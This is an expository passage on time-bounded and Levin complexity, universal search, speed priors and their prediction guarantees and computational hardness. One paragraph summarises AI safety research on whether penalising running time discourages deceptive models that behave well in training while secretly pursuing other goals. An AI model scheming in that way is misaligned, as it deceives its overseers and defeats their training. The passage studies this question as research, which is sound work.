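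If t is too small for the machine to write x, no program qualifies. Once t is large enough for a program that contains x to print it, K^t(x) is at most about the length of x. Raising t can only admit more programs, so K^t(x) never increases as t grows, and it reaches K(x) when one of the shortest programs has time to finish. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the curve of K^t(x) against t the boundary of the string's complexity-runtime profile. Typically the curve stays flat for a while, then drops when t becomes large enough for a shorter but slower program to finish.

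Consider an invented string of a million bits that consists of one block of 10,000 bits repeated 100 times. The block looks random, but a slow calculation produces it from a short formula. Suppose that only three programs matter:

| Time limit in steps | K^t(x) in bits | Shortest program within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million to 5 million | 1,000,100 | Quotes the whole string |
| 5 million to 1 trillion | 10,300 | Quotes the block and repeats it |
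| 1 trillion or more | 700 | Calculates the block and repeats it |

Running time alone would select the first program, and length alone would select the third. Any limit between five million and a trillion steps selects the second, which is a real hypothesis because it predicts another copy of the block if it is allowed to continue. The third program makes the same prediction but takes 200,000 times as long. It has an advantage only if the data go on to a new block from the same formula, which the second program can't predict.

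A time limit thus gets rid of the bare table without requiring an endless wait, but someone has to choose t without guidance from the definition. A limit of 999 billion steps excludes the 700-bit program, but a limit of a trillion admits it with no penalty for its slowness. Changing the machine also affects the curve's two axes differently. If the new machine squares every running time, the drops move to 25 trillion and 10^24 steps, while the heights change only by the length of an interpreter.

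Some curves drop very late. The short program for a halting string finishes within the limit only when t reaches Busy Beaver times. Charles Bennett called strings logically deep if their curves still drop substantially at very long running times.

A long flat stretch is some evidence that the curve has finished falling. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, for strings drawn from the universal prior, the probability of another drop decreases exponentially with the time since the last one, measured on the Busy Beaver scale. If the last drop came at BB(40) and there has been none by BB(60), the probability of another is about 2^(−20), or one in a million, up to a factor polynomial in the string's length. They found the same trend in experiments with three simple universal systems, where the running times were feasible. The result applies to typical strings, and the curves of some strings do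 drop again after any given wait.

### Computing K^t

Unlike K, K^t is computable. One can run every program up to the length of the quoting program for at most t steps each and keep the shortest that prints x. Each run stops after at most t steps, so the search doesn't require solving the halting problem. The search would be finite even without the length limit set by the quoting program. On the machine in *Reconfiguration of Time-Bounded Descriptions* (2026), the head that reads the program moves at most one cell per step, so it can read at most the first t bits in t steps.

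This doesn't make K computable, because no computable rule gives how large t must be for the curve to reach K(x). The search is also infeasible. For a string of 100 bits, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and testing them all at 10^18 per second would take about 80,000 years.

Soviet researchers in the 1960s already thought the problem might require "brute-force search", according to Liu and Pass (2020) in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Whether a much faster method exists is still unknown. In its yes-or-no form, the question is whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check (with t counted as part of the size of the problem). If P equals NP, every such problem is also quick to solve, and K^t is easy to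 compute. A proof that K^t is hard to compute would therefore show that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow believes that they differ but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has shown the problem to be NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP. Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, show that if strong cryptographic assumptions hold, approximate versions of the problem are not NP-hard under reductions that also translate the solutions of one problem into solutions of the other. This is a reason to doubt that the most direct kind of proof will work, at least for these versions.

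The strongest evidence of hardness comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial time limit that allows at least slightly more steps than the string has bits. "Mildly hard" means that, for large enough n, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least some small fraction of n-bit strings, such as one in n².

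One direction uses the pseudorandom generators that one-way functions make possible. Suppose that a generator with a 300-bit program stretches a 500-bit seed to 1,000 bits. Its outputs have fast programs of about 800 bits, while hardly any random strings of that length have programs that short. A fast algorithm for K^t could therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings, which no fast algorithm can do if the generator is secure. This older argument needs an algorithm that is right about every string. An algorithm that is only usually right could fail on all the generator's outputs, because they make up at most one in 2^500 of the strings. Liu and Pass extend the argument to such algorithms with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a low error rate must be right about many of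 them.

The proof of the other direction uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Inverting it on ℓ and a string x means finding a program of length ℓ that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do this efficiently for most inputs could try each ℓ in turn and take the smallest that works, which would give K^t(x) for most strings. So if K^t is hard to compute, inverting the function must be hard too.

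Approximating K^t(x) doesn't avoid the difficulty. Guessing that K^t(x) equals the length of x is nearly right for almost every string, but this doesn't help anyone find a pattern. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm even slightly better than this guess could break one-way functions.

Their theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, which is not how most data arise. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) extends the connection to strings from other sources, when the program that reproduces the string has no time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if some efficient process generates strings that are hard, on average, to compress to nearly their shortest possible length. So if secure cryptography is possible, some data produced by a fast process have short explanations that no efficient method can reliably find.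 This result doesn't imply that the data usually studied in science are of this kind.

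## Length plus the logarithm of running time

A time limit excludes programs that are too slow but doesn't distinguish among the rest, and someone has to choose it. Levin's measure replaces the limit with a penalty that grows slowly with running time. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program runs. The Levin complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is the smallest such sum among programs that output x. The t is part of the name and doesn't stand for a number of steps.

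*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) states that Kt for a string of n bits lies between log n and about n + log n. The lower bound holds because writing n bits takes at least n steps, and the upper bound holds because a program can always contain the string and print it. The short program for a halting string no longer counts as simple on this measure, because its running time outgrows every computable function, and so does the logarithm of that time. Once the string is long enough, a program that contains it in full has a lower total.

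### Universal search

The logarithm comes from a method of searching for programs. Suppose we want to find a program that prints x, and we can test any candidate by running it. If we run the candidates one after another, we get stuck on the first one that never halts. Universal search, which Levin published in 1973, runs them all in parallel and gives each a share of the computing time equal to 2^(−length). These shares sum to at most one because the programs form a prefix-free set.

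A program of length l that needs t steps finishes after about 2^l × t steps of the search. The logarithm of that number is l + log t, which is the program's Levin cost. For example, a 20-bit program gets about one step in a million. If it needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about 1.05 billion steps of the search. The logarithm of 1.05 billion is about 29.97, which is the sum of the program's length, 20, and log 1,000, about 9.97.

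Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − length) steps, starting afresh each time:

| Length of program | Steps in phase 29 | Steps in phase 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 bits | 512 | 1,024 |
| 25 bits | 16 | 32 |
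| 30 bits | 0 | 1 |

The 20-bit program runs out of time in phase 29 and finishes in phase 30. In general, a program finishes in phase i exactly when its Levin cost is at most i. Restarting programs in each phase adds little running time, because phase i takes at most 2^i steps and all the earlier phases together take no more than that.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, Levin (2026) states that searching in order of Kt is the fastest way, up to a constant factor, to solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is because any other method is itself a program. If that program is 100 bits long, the search gives it one step in 2^100, so the search takes at most about 2^100 times as long as the program alone, plus the time to check the answers. This factor does not grow with the size of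 the problem, but it is about 10^30, so the theorem is of little practical help.

The same idea applies to mathematical proofs, which are quick to check but can be hard to find. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* measures how hard a statement is to prove by the lowest Kt of any of its proofs. The program that prints the proof receives the statement as input, and the statement's length does not count toward Kt. A long proof can have a low Kt if a short, fast program generates it.

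### What one bit buys

In Levin's measure, adding one bit to a program's length raises the total as much as doubling its running time. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another can therefore run 1,024 times as long and have the same total.

Taking the logarithm makes running time count for very little. Of the three programs for the million-bit string made of a repeated block, the one that quotes the whole string totals about 1,000,121 bits under Levin's measure, and the one that quotes the block totals about 10,322. The program that calculates the block from a formula has by far the lowest total, about 740 bits, because its trillion steps add only 40 bits to its length of 700.

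A computer that had made 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have made about 2^118 steps. Running time therefore adds less than 120 bits, or 15 characters of text, to Levin's measure for any program that such a computer could have finished. If two such programs differ in length by thousands of bits, the measure ranks them in the same order as length does. Running time can affect the ranking when the lengths are close or when one of the programs is far too slow to finish.

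### Other weights, and a linear charge

Levin cost belongs to a family of scores of the form

a × length + b × log(running time),

with a and b both equal to one. The ranking depends only on the ratio b/a, which is the number of bits of length that one doubling of time costs. As b approaches zero, the shortest program wins and speed only breaks ties. As a approaches zero, the fastest program wins, which usually means one that quotes the data.

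Another option is a charge in proportion to the running time itself, so that the score is length + c × time. The table shows which of the three programs each kind of charge selects:

| Program selected | Logarithmic charge, bits per doubling | Linear charge, bits per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the block (700 bits, 1 trillion steps) | Below 545 | Below 0.0096 |
| Quotes the block (10,300 bits, 5 million steps) | 545 to about 749,000 | 0.0096 to about 330,000 |
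| Quotes everything (1,000,100 bits, 2 million steps) | Above 749,000 | Above 330,000 |

With a logarithmic penalty on running time, the difference in penalty between two programs depends on the ratio of their running times. Going from one second to two therefore adds as much to the penalty as going from one year to two. Under a linear penalty, which depends on the difference in running times, the extra year would add about 30 million times as much as the extra second.

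A linear time penalty therefore works much like a time limit. At one bit per million steps, a program that runs for a trillion steps incurs a penalty of a million bits. A program that quotes the million-bit string scores about the same, so no slower program can beat it, however short. With a logarithmic penalty at Levin's rate, a program would have to run for about 2^1,000,000 steps to incur a million-bit penalty. The linear penalty has no sharp cut-off, but someone still has to choose c, and switching to a machine that takes ten times as many steps makes the penalty ten times as large. Under the logarithmic penalty, that switch adds the same 3.3 bits to every program's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

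### What fixes the weights

If the score is to define a prior, the weights 2^(−score) must have a finite sum, which requires a to be at least one. If a is smaller, the programs that quote a string have infinite total weight, whatever b is. When a is at least one, the sum is finite for any non-negative b, so this requirement doesn't determine how heavily running time should count.

In a search, doubling a program's running time delays it as much as halving its share of the computer. If the rest of the score is the negative logarithm of the share, b must therefore be one. But other shares are possible, such as 2^(−2 × length), which also sum to less than one and give a cost of 2 × length + log(time). Filan and colleagues show that one of the two speed priors they study weights programs this way, while the other uses Levin cost. The argument for Levin's shares is that they are close to the largest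 a prefix-free set allows, so they don't delay any program longer than necessary.

A second result of Levin's seems to single out Kt. A machine can list the strings whose Kt is n in time exponential in n (2^n steps), and no other measure with this property is smaller than Kt by more than a constant factor. Suppose another measure gives x the value n, and a machine lists all strings with this value in 2^n steps. We can then specify x by its position in the list, which takes at most n bits. Producing the list takes 2^n steps, which adds another n, so Kt(x) is at most about 2n. The other measure can still be about half of Kt, so the result does not settle how to weight length against the logarithm of running time.

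The rate also depends on the machine. If a new machine needs t² steps to do what the old one did in t, the logarithm of every running time doubles, so b = 1 on the new machine ranks programs the same way as b = 2 on the old one. One bit per doubling is therefore a precise rate only among machines that can simulate each other with only a constant-factor slowdown.

Search time is also a reason to examine a hypothesis early rather than a reason to believe it. Evidence about which programs describe the world might instead determine how to weight length against time, but that evidence is mixed. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger observes that quantum mechanics takes little space to write down but is notoriously slow to simulate. Physicists know much faster approximations, yet nature doesn't seem to follow them, which suggests that time should have little weight in fundamental physics. But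 Hubinger also points out that evolution favoured fast computation in brains, because faster computation tends to use less energy, so time might deserve more weight in hypotheses about animals and people. The best weighting may differ between subjects.

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated online whether penalizing both length and running time would keep machine learning from producing programs that behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argued that it probably would. An honest program has to store the goal it was trained on, which makes it slightly longer, whereas a deceptive one with a simpler goal has to work out each time that it should behave well, which makes it slower. The honest program has the lower penalty if time is weighted heavily enough relative to length. Hubinger had already objected in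 *Musings on the Speed Prior* that it is very hard to know whether the time saved would outweigh the extra length, and that a program with memory could work out its strategy once and store it. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) favoured penalizing average running time, since a penalty on the maximum would leave a program free to scheme during easy tasks. It conceded that the program with the lowest penalty among those that perform well might still misbehave. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed that the extra reasoning might use 0.1% of a model's computation, while a simpler goal might save 0.0001% of its parameters. He thought the extra computation probably mattered more, but that both effects could easily be too small to matter given the noise in training. His comparison depends on treating the two percentages as equally important. At Levin's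 rate, a slowdown of 0.1% adds only about 0.0014 bits to the penalty, so a deceptive program would have the lower total if it were a single bit shorter.

### How hard it is to compute Kt

Universal search computes Kt(x) by running until some program prints x, which takes time exponential in the length of x. Researchers believe that no method is fundamentally faster, but nobody has proved it. Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether Kt(x) is at most s is a long-standing open problem, according to an October 2026 survey by Goldberg and colleagues.

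The lack of a proof that Kt is hard is more surprising than the lack of one for K^t, because a proof for K^t would also show that P and NP differ. A proof for Kt would only show that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time solution, which has been known for decades.

The corresponding question has been answered for rKt, a randomized version of the measure that allows programs to flip coins and requires only that they print x with probability at least 2/3. Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm computes rKt. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), even distinguishing low rKt values from much higher ones is hard.

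The proof assumes, for contradiction, that rKt is easy to compute. One could then quickly tell structured strings from random ones, and a known technique turns such a test into a randomized algorithm that learns any function with a small circuit. Another theorem shows that if such a learner exists, some problem solvable in randomized exponential time has no small circuits. But small circuits can translate every problem solvable in randomized exponential time into a question about rKt, so under the assumption all of these problems would have small circuits, which contradicts the previous step.

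The argument doesn't carry over to Kt because the learner it produces is randomized. Goldberg and colleagues explain why a deterministic learner would be enough. Consider the function that is 1 on n-bit strings whose Kt is at least n − log n and 0 on all others. If Kt were easy to compute, this function would have a small circuit, so the learner should be able to learn it by querying its value at chosen inputs. But a deterministic learner that takes noticeably fewer than 2^n steps computes each query by a fixed and fairly fast calculation, so every string it queries has low Kt and the answer is always 0. The learner therefore can't distinguish this function from one that is 0 everywhere, even though the function is 1 on almost all strings. This contradiction shows that Kt can't be easy to compute if such a learner exists. To complete the argument, one would have to build the learner from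 the assumption that Kt is easy to compute, and a way to do that is still missing.

*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses further variants, including pKt, under which x is simple if it has low Kt given most choices of a long, shared random string. Kt, rKt and pKt are roughly equal under plausible but unproved assumptions about how well deterministic programs can replace randomized ones. Since even approximating rKt is hard, Kt would also be hard to compute under those assumptions.

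They mainly study nKt, a measure in which the program may guess. Every sequence of guesses must lead the program either to print x or to report failure, and at least one must lead it to print x. They prove that, for some constant ε > 0, no proof system has a proof checkable in fewer than 2^(εn) steps for every true statement of the form nKt(x) ≤ s or nKt(x) > s. Earlier work had ruled out only proofs checkable in polynomial time. For a version that combines guesses with coin flips, they show that polynomial-size circuits, and even somewhat larger ones, can't tell low values from nearly maximal ones.

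Kt also lacks a basic property of K, which is that, up to a logarithmic term, K of a pair of strings equals K of the first plus K of the second given the first, in either order. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that this fails for Kt, and a 2026 paper extended the result to rKt. One-way functions illustrate the failure. Let x be 1,000 coin flips, and let y be another 1,000-bit string that a fast program computes from x, but from which x can be recovered only by trying every candidate. Describing x and then computing y takes little more than 1,000 bits. Describing y first also takes about 1,000 bits, but getting from y to x then adds another 1,000, either to quote x or for the logarithm of the time needed to search 2^1,000 candidates. K doesn't count the search time. Under Kt, the total for explaining two observations one at a time can therefore depend heavily on which comes first.

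### Charging a language model for its thinking

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) applies Levin's idea to language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. It aims to measure how much a hint helps a model produce a given result, such as a proof. The language model takes the place of the universal machine. The description length of the result is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model outputs it after a certain amount of thinking. The measure adds to this the logarithm of the number of tokens (the word fragments that the model processes) in that thinking.

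For each chain of thought, Pass takes the stopping point with the lowest total. He then takes the median over many chains, so that one lucky chain in a billion makes no difference. The value of a hint is the amount by which it lowers this median. In an invented example with typical chains of thought, the totals might be:

| Case | Probability of the result | Cost of one attempt, in tokens | Total in bits |
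|---|---|---|---|
| No hint, hardly any thinking | About 1 in a million | 64 | 20 + 6 = 26 |
| No hint, long thinking | 1/4 | 4,096 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Hint, short thinking | 1/2 | 256 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

Without the hint, the best total is 14 bits, so the hint is worth 5 bits.

The logarithm has the same justification as in universal search. If each attempt takes 4,096 tokens and succeeds a quarter of the time, producing the result takes 16,384 (2^14) tokens on average. With the hint, it takes 512 (2^9). A hint worth 5 bits therefore reduces the expected number of tokens by a factor of 32. Pass proves that this relation holds exactly for the median number of tokens, provided that each new attempt starts from the same chain of thought.

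Unlike Kt, the measure is practical to estimate, by sampling chains of thought and reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to the result, without searching through programs. However, it applies only to one model. It also differs from Kt in that random choices made during the thinking add only to the time, not to the description length. A hint can have a negative value, because the model may be unable to ignore misleading text. If the result is a long random string, a prompt that contains the string gets credit for nearly all of its bits, so the measure is informative about useful ideas only when the result is itself worth having.

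## Speed priors: predicting with a penalty on running time

Levin complexity depends on the single best program for a string. Prediction needs a prior, which, like the universal prior M, adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such prior to penalize running time and called it the speed prior. Filan and colleagues later introduced a close variant and proved most of what is known about how well the two predict. They call Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast and their own S_Kt.

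The machine in this setting prints its output from left to right, can't erase anything, and may go on printing forever. A program fits the data x if its output begins with x, and its running time for x is the number of steps it takes to print x.

### The FAST procedure

S_Fast takes its name from a procedure called FAST, which is the phased version of universal search without a target. Instead of testing the outputs, FAST writes them all one after another, separated by blanks. A program still gets 2^(i − length) steps in phase i, so the first three phases look like this:

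| Length of program | Number of programs | Steps each, phase 1 | Steps each, phase 2 | Steps each, phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total steps | | 2 | 8 | 24 |

Every length gets the same total, so phase i takes i × 2^i steps. (The total would be at most 2^i if FAST ran only a prefix-free set of programs, but here it tries every string of up to i bits.)

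Like universal search, FAST is slower than the fastest program for a sequence only by a factor that doesn't depend on n, the number of bits printed. Schmidhuber points out that some other ways of generating every string are much slower. A procedure that lists all strings in order of length reaches a run of n ones only after about 2^n other strings, whereas FAST reaches it after a number of steps proportional to n. FAST eventually prints every string, including every halting string, but its output doesn't show which one is right.

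### From phases to a prior

Let S_i(x) be the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that print x in phase i. This is the chance that coin flips spell out a program that prints x within its share of the phase. As i grows, S_i(x) rises towards M(x), but no computable rule gives a phase at which it has arrived. M therefore corresponds to waiting for a last phase that never comes. Schmidhuber averages over the phases instead. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability:

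S_Fast(x) = 1/2 × S_1(x) + 1/4 × S_2(x) + 1/8 × S_3(x) + …

To see what this means for a single program, suppose it has l bits and needs t steps to print x. It first finishes in phase i, where i is its Levin cost, l + log t, rounded up to a whole number. It finishes again in every later phase. Its total contribution is

2^(−l) × (2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + 2^(−i−2) + …) = 2^(−l) × 2 × 2^(−i).

Because i exceeds l + log t by less than one, 2 × 2^(−i) is between one and two times 2^(−l)/t. The contribution is therefore 2^(−2l)/t, up to a factor of two. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first finishes in phase 30 and contributes 2^(−49) in total, while the formula gives about 2^(−50).

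Length counts twice in this weight. A longer program gets a smaller share of each phase, so it needs a later and less probable phase to finish, and coin flips are also less likely to produce it. S_Kt counts length only once, giving each program the weight 2^(−l)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. A program 10 bits shorter than another has the same weight if it runs 1,024 times as long under S_Kt, as in Levin's measure, or about a million times as long under S_Fast.

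Both priors can also be described in terms of a machine that runs on coin flips until a random deadline. For S_Kt, the deadline is at least t steps away with probability 1/t, and S_Kt(x) is the probability that the output by then begins with x. Schmidhuber's sampling procedure, GUESS, is similar, but it halves the time limit whenever the machine reads another bit of its program, which adds the second penalty for length. GUESS always stops, but its expected running time is infinite because each doubling of the time limit is half as likely as the one before.

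S_Fast's double penalty on program length matters most for noise. The shortest program for 100 typical coin flips contains them verbatim, so M gives the string a probability of roughly 2^(−100), while S_Fast gives it roughly 2^(−200). There are nearly 2^100 such strings, so S_Fast gives all of them together a probability of only about 2^(−100), or less than one in 10^30, whereas S_Kt gives them about one in 100.

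A reader of Schmidhuber's paper, in a December 2000 message quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2000), saw some sense in favouring strings that are fast to compute, but none in making random strings "much more unlikely than they have to be". The reader suspected that this explained one of the paper's more surprising conclusions, that the apparent randomness in physics comes from a pseudorandom generator.

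### What makes them speed priors

Schmidhuber derived his prior by postulating that the total probability of all data that no program can compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) relaxed this to "at most inversely proportional", a condition that S_Kt satisfies.

S_Kt assigns a total probability of at most 1/t to the strings that no program can print within t steps. If a string can't be printed within t steps, neither can any longer string that begins with it. S_Kt(x) already includes the probability of everything that begins with x, so to avoid double counting we sum over only the shortest of these strings, those whose proper beginnings can all be printed within t steps. A program of length n that prints one of them takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(−n)/t. None of these shortest strings is the beginning of another,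 so on this kind of machine none of their programs is the beginning of another either. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−n) for these programs therefore sum to at most one, which gives the bound of 1/t.

The machine can produce data that take more than t steps to compute only if its random deadline is more than t steps away, which has a probability of at most 1/t. All data that take more than a million steps to compute therefore together have at most one millionth of the probability. Under M, by contrast, a short program keeps its full weight even if it runs for a Busy Beaver time.

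The penalty on running time also makes all long data improbable. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so the total probability of all n-bit strings is at most about 1/n, and any infinite sequence has probability zero. Prediction is still possible because it only compares the probabilities of the possible continuations, but the improbability of long data adds to the losses calculated below.

The other characteristic property is that slow programs lose all influence in the limit. Suppose that some program of l bits prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be a function that grows faster than f(n). This one program contributes at least 2^(−l)/f(n) to S_Kt. All the programs that need at least g(n) steps contribute at most 1/g(n) between them, by the same argument as before. The ratio of the slow programs' share to the fast program's share is therefore at most

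2^l × f(n)/g(n),

which goes to zero as n grows. Schmidhuber proved the corresponding result for S_Fast.

The ratio may get close to its limit only after a great deal of data. If a 20-bit program takes n steps for n bits of data and its slow rivals take at least n², the bound on the ratio is 2^20/n. This bound falls to 1 after about a million bits and to 1/1000 after about a billion. For a 100-bit program, it reaches 1 only after 2^100 bits, far more data than anyone will ever have.

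Herrmann and Schmidhuber extend their result about late drops in the curve of K^t(x) to the speed prior. For objects drawn from it, the chance of another drop is close to zero from the start, whereas under the universal prior it decreases gradually. They call the speed prior the most "conservative" of the priors they compare, because using it means treating the best compression found so far as final.

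### How well S_Kt predicts

Schmidhuber's guarantee for S_Fast assumed that the data come from a process that obeys his postulate. Filan and colleagues wanted a guarantee that assumes only that the source is estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the source's probability for any string to within a constant factor, in time polynomial in the string's length. Examples include a biased coin and any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time.

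Let L be the expected total loss over n predictions of someone who knows the source, with each prediction losing between 0 and 1. If each error costs 1, L is the expected number of errors. They prove that predicting with S_Kt loses at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

more than this, where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. D is the expected natural logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability for the data and S_Kt's. For M, the corresponding quantity stays below a fixed limit however large n becomes.

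The proof has to show that S_Kt never gives the data much less probability than the source does. It uses a decoder that assigns each string a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the string's probability, and reads its program as the binary digits of a point on that line. As soon as the digits read so far fix the stretch for the next bit of output, the decoder prints that bit. A string x with source probability P(x) then has a program for the decoder that is only a few bits longer than −log P(x). The decoder needs the probabilities of two continuations at each of n steps, and each takes polynomial time to calculate, so the whole run takes polynomial time. It follows that

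S_Kt(x) ≥ constant × P(x) / (a polynomial in n).

This is the dominance property of M with an extra division by a polynomial, whose logarithm makes D grow with log n.

Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 2^(−100) and the polynomial is n³. After a million predictions, D is at most 100 × ln 2 + 3 × ln 1,000,000, or about 111. If someone who knew the source would make 100,000 errors, S_Kt makes at most about 6,900 more. The bound for M was about 5,300 with a 100-bit hypothesis.

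If the source is deterministic, the argument that limited M's mistakes also shows that S_Kt makes at most −log S_Kt(x) errors. The same argument works for S_Fast, where Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences that a program prints in polynomial time. For a sequence that a 100-bit program prints in n³ steps, the maximum numbers of errors are, leaving out constants:

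| Bits predicted | M | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 190 | 290 |

Both speed priors therefore predict such a sequence almost as well as M does. S_Fast makes another 100 errors because it penalizes length twice, but this number doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

### Why noise blocks the proof for S_Fast

The program for data from a random source contains two kinds of bits. Some describe the source, and their number is fixed. The others pick out what actually happened, and their number grows with the data. S_Fast charges double for both, so the inequality above becomes

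S_Fast(x) ≥ constant × P(x)² / (a polynomial in n).

The square adds the source's entropy to the bound on D, and for most random sources the entropy grows in proportion to n. For example, a coin that comes up 0 four times out of five has an entropy of about 0.72 bits per flip, or 0.5 in the natural logarithms that D uses. The term 2D then grows by about one error per flip, so the bound holds even if S_Fast is wrong on every flip.

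A useless bound doesn't show that S_Fast predicts badly. Suppose, though nobody has shown this, that S_Fast behaved like the square of the source's probabilities. For the biased coin, the squares of 4/5 and 1/5 are in the ratio 16:1, so S_Fast would predict a 0 with probability 16/17 instead of 4/5. That would be bad for betting, but S_Fast would still favor the more likely symbol at every step. Whether the double penalty matters could therefore depend on how one uses the predictions.

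Filan and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that the guarantee fails for S_Fast on random sources, and no later work seems to have settled the question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of their co-author Jan Leike, reports no such results for S_Fast. For S_Kt, it adds that the time-averaged gap between predicted and true probabilities shrinks to zero on data from any source estimable in polynomial time.

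### What the priors cost to compute

Schmidhuber had proved that S_Fast is computable but hadn't given the running time. Filan and colleagues approximate it by running FAST for k phases and adding up the contributions to S_Fast(x). The later phases have a combined probability of 2^(−k), so they can't add more than that. They can stop once 2^(−k) is a small fraction of S_Fast(x). The program that contains x and prints it ensures that S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n) for a string of n bits, so k needs to be only a little more than 2n. The total number of steps is then exponential in n.

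This doesn't work as well for S_Kt. After k phases, FAST hasn't run any program longer than k bits, and a huge number of such programs may print x. Their total contribution to S_Fast is small because S_Fast penalizes length a second time. Under S_Kt, their weight is limited only by the more than k steps it takes to read a program of more than k bits, so together they could still contribute about 1/k. S_Kt(x) may be as low as about 2^(−n), so k has to be larger than 2^n for this contribution to be small in comparison, and the number of steps is exponential in k.

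For a 20-bit string, leaving out smaller factors, approximating S_Fast takes about 40 phases and a trillion steps, while approximating S_Kt takes about a million phases and 2^1,000,000 steps. The factor that blocks the proof for noisy data is therefore also the reason S_Fast takes so much less computation to approximate.

Both S_Fast and S_Kt take less time to compute when some program prints the sequence in polynomial time. If that program has l bits, S_Fast(x) can't be very small, so FAST reaches the required accuracy in polynomial time. However, the polynomial contains the factor 2^(2l), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. For S_Kt, the time falls from doubly exponential to exponential in a polynomial of n.

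These figures are for the best known methods. The lower bound is only that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately, and Filan and colleagues say they don't know how to close the gap. A much faster way to compute S_Kt might therefore exist.

### The adversarial sequence

The lower bound is proved by contradiction, using the priors' success at prediction. Suppose that some program approximates S_Kt in polynomial time, to within a fixed percentage. We can then build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing the bit that the approximation considers less likely, with ties going to 1. Running the approximation at every step computes this sequence in polynomial time, so S_Kt learns it with only logarithmically many errors, and the same guarantee holds for an approximation this close. But a predictor that follows the approximation, and guesses 0 in a tie, is wrong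 every time. With the figures in the table above, it would have to make at most about 160 errors in a million predictions and also make a million, so no such approximation can exist.

Nearly the same argument works for S_Fast, using the probabilities it gives to the actual bits instead of the number of errors. S_Fast can still be quick to compute on easy sequences, because the sequence built against it is not easy.

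Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can match M has the same form, and *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) gives a version that allows for rounding. This version estimates the predictor's probability to within 1/6 and uses the estimate to choose the next bit, so that the predictor always gives the wrong bit a probability of more than 1/3. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence in a class of computable sequences can't be so easy to compute that the sequence constructed against it also belongs to the class. For example, M learns every computable sequence but is uncomputable, and the speed priors learn every polynomial-time sequence but take more than polynomial time to compute.

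### Fixing the time limit in advance

One way to avoid the adversary is to learn a smaller class. For example, according to the same paper, a computable procedure can combine all the primitive recursive predictors. Programs for primitive recursive functions need only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts, so every such program halts.

*Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (Vovk, 1989) had already applied this idea to polynomial time. As Filan and colleagues describe it, Vovk's approach fixes two limits in advance. For a string of n bits, a program must calculate the probability the source gives the string within γ(n) steps, and may read at most α(n) bits of its own code. If α grows like log n, γ is a polynomial, and both are quick to calculate, then a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source within the limits.

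α must grow this slowly so that there are few enough pieces of code for a predictor to run them all. With a limit of 3 × log n bits, there are only about n³. If each may take n² steps, running them all takes about n⁵ steps. The adversary's sequence then also takes about n⁵ steps to compute. This exceeds the limit of n², so the predictor's failure on it is not a contradiction.

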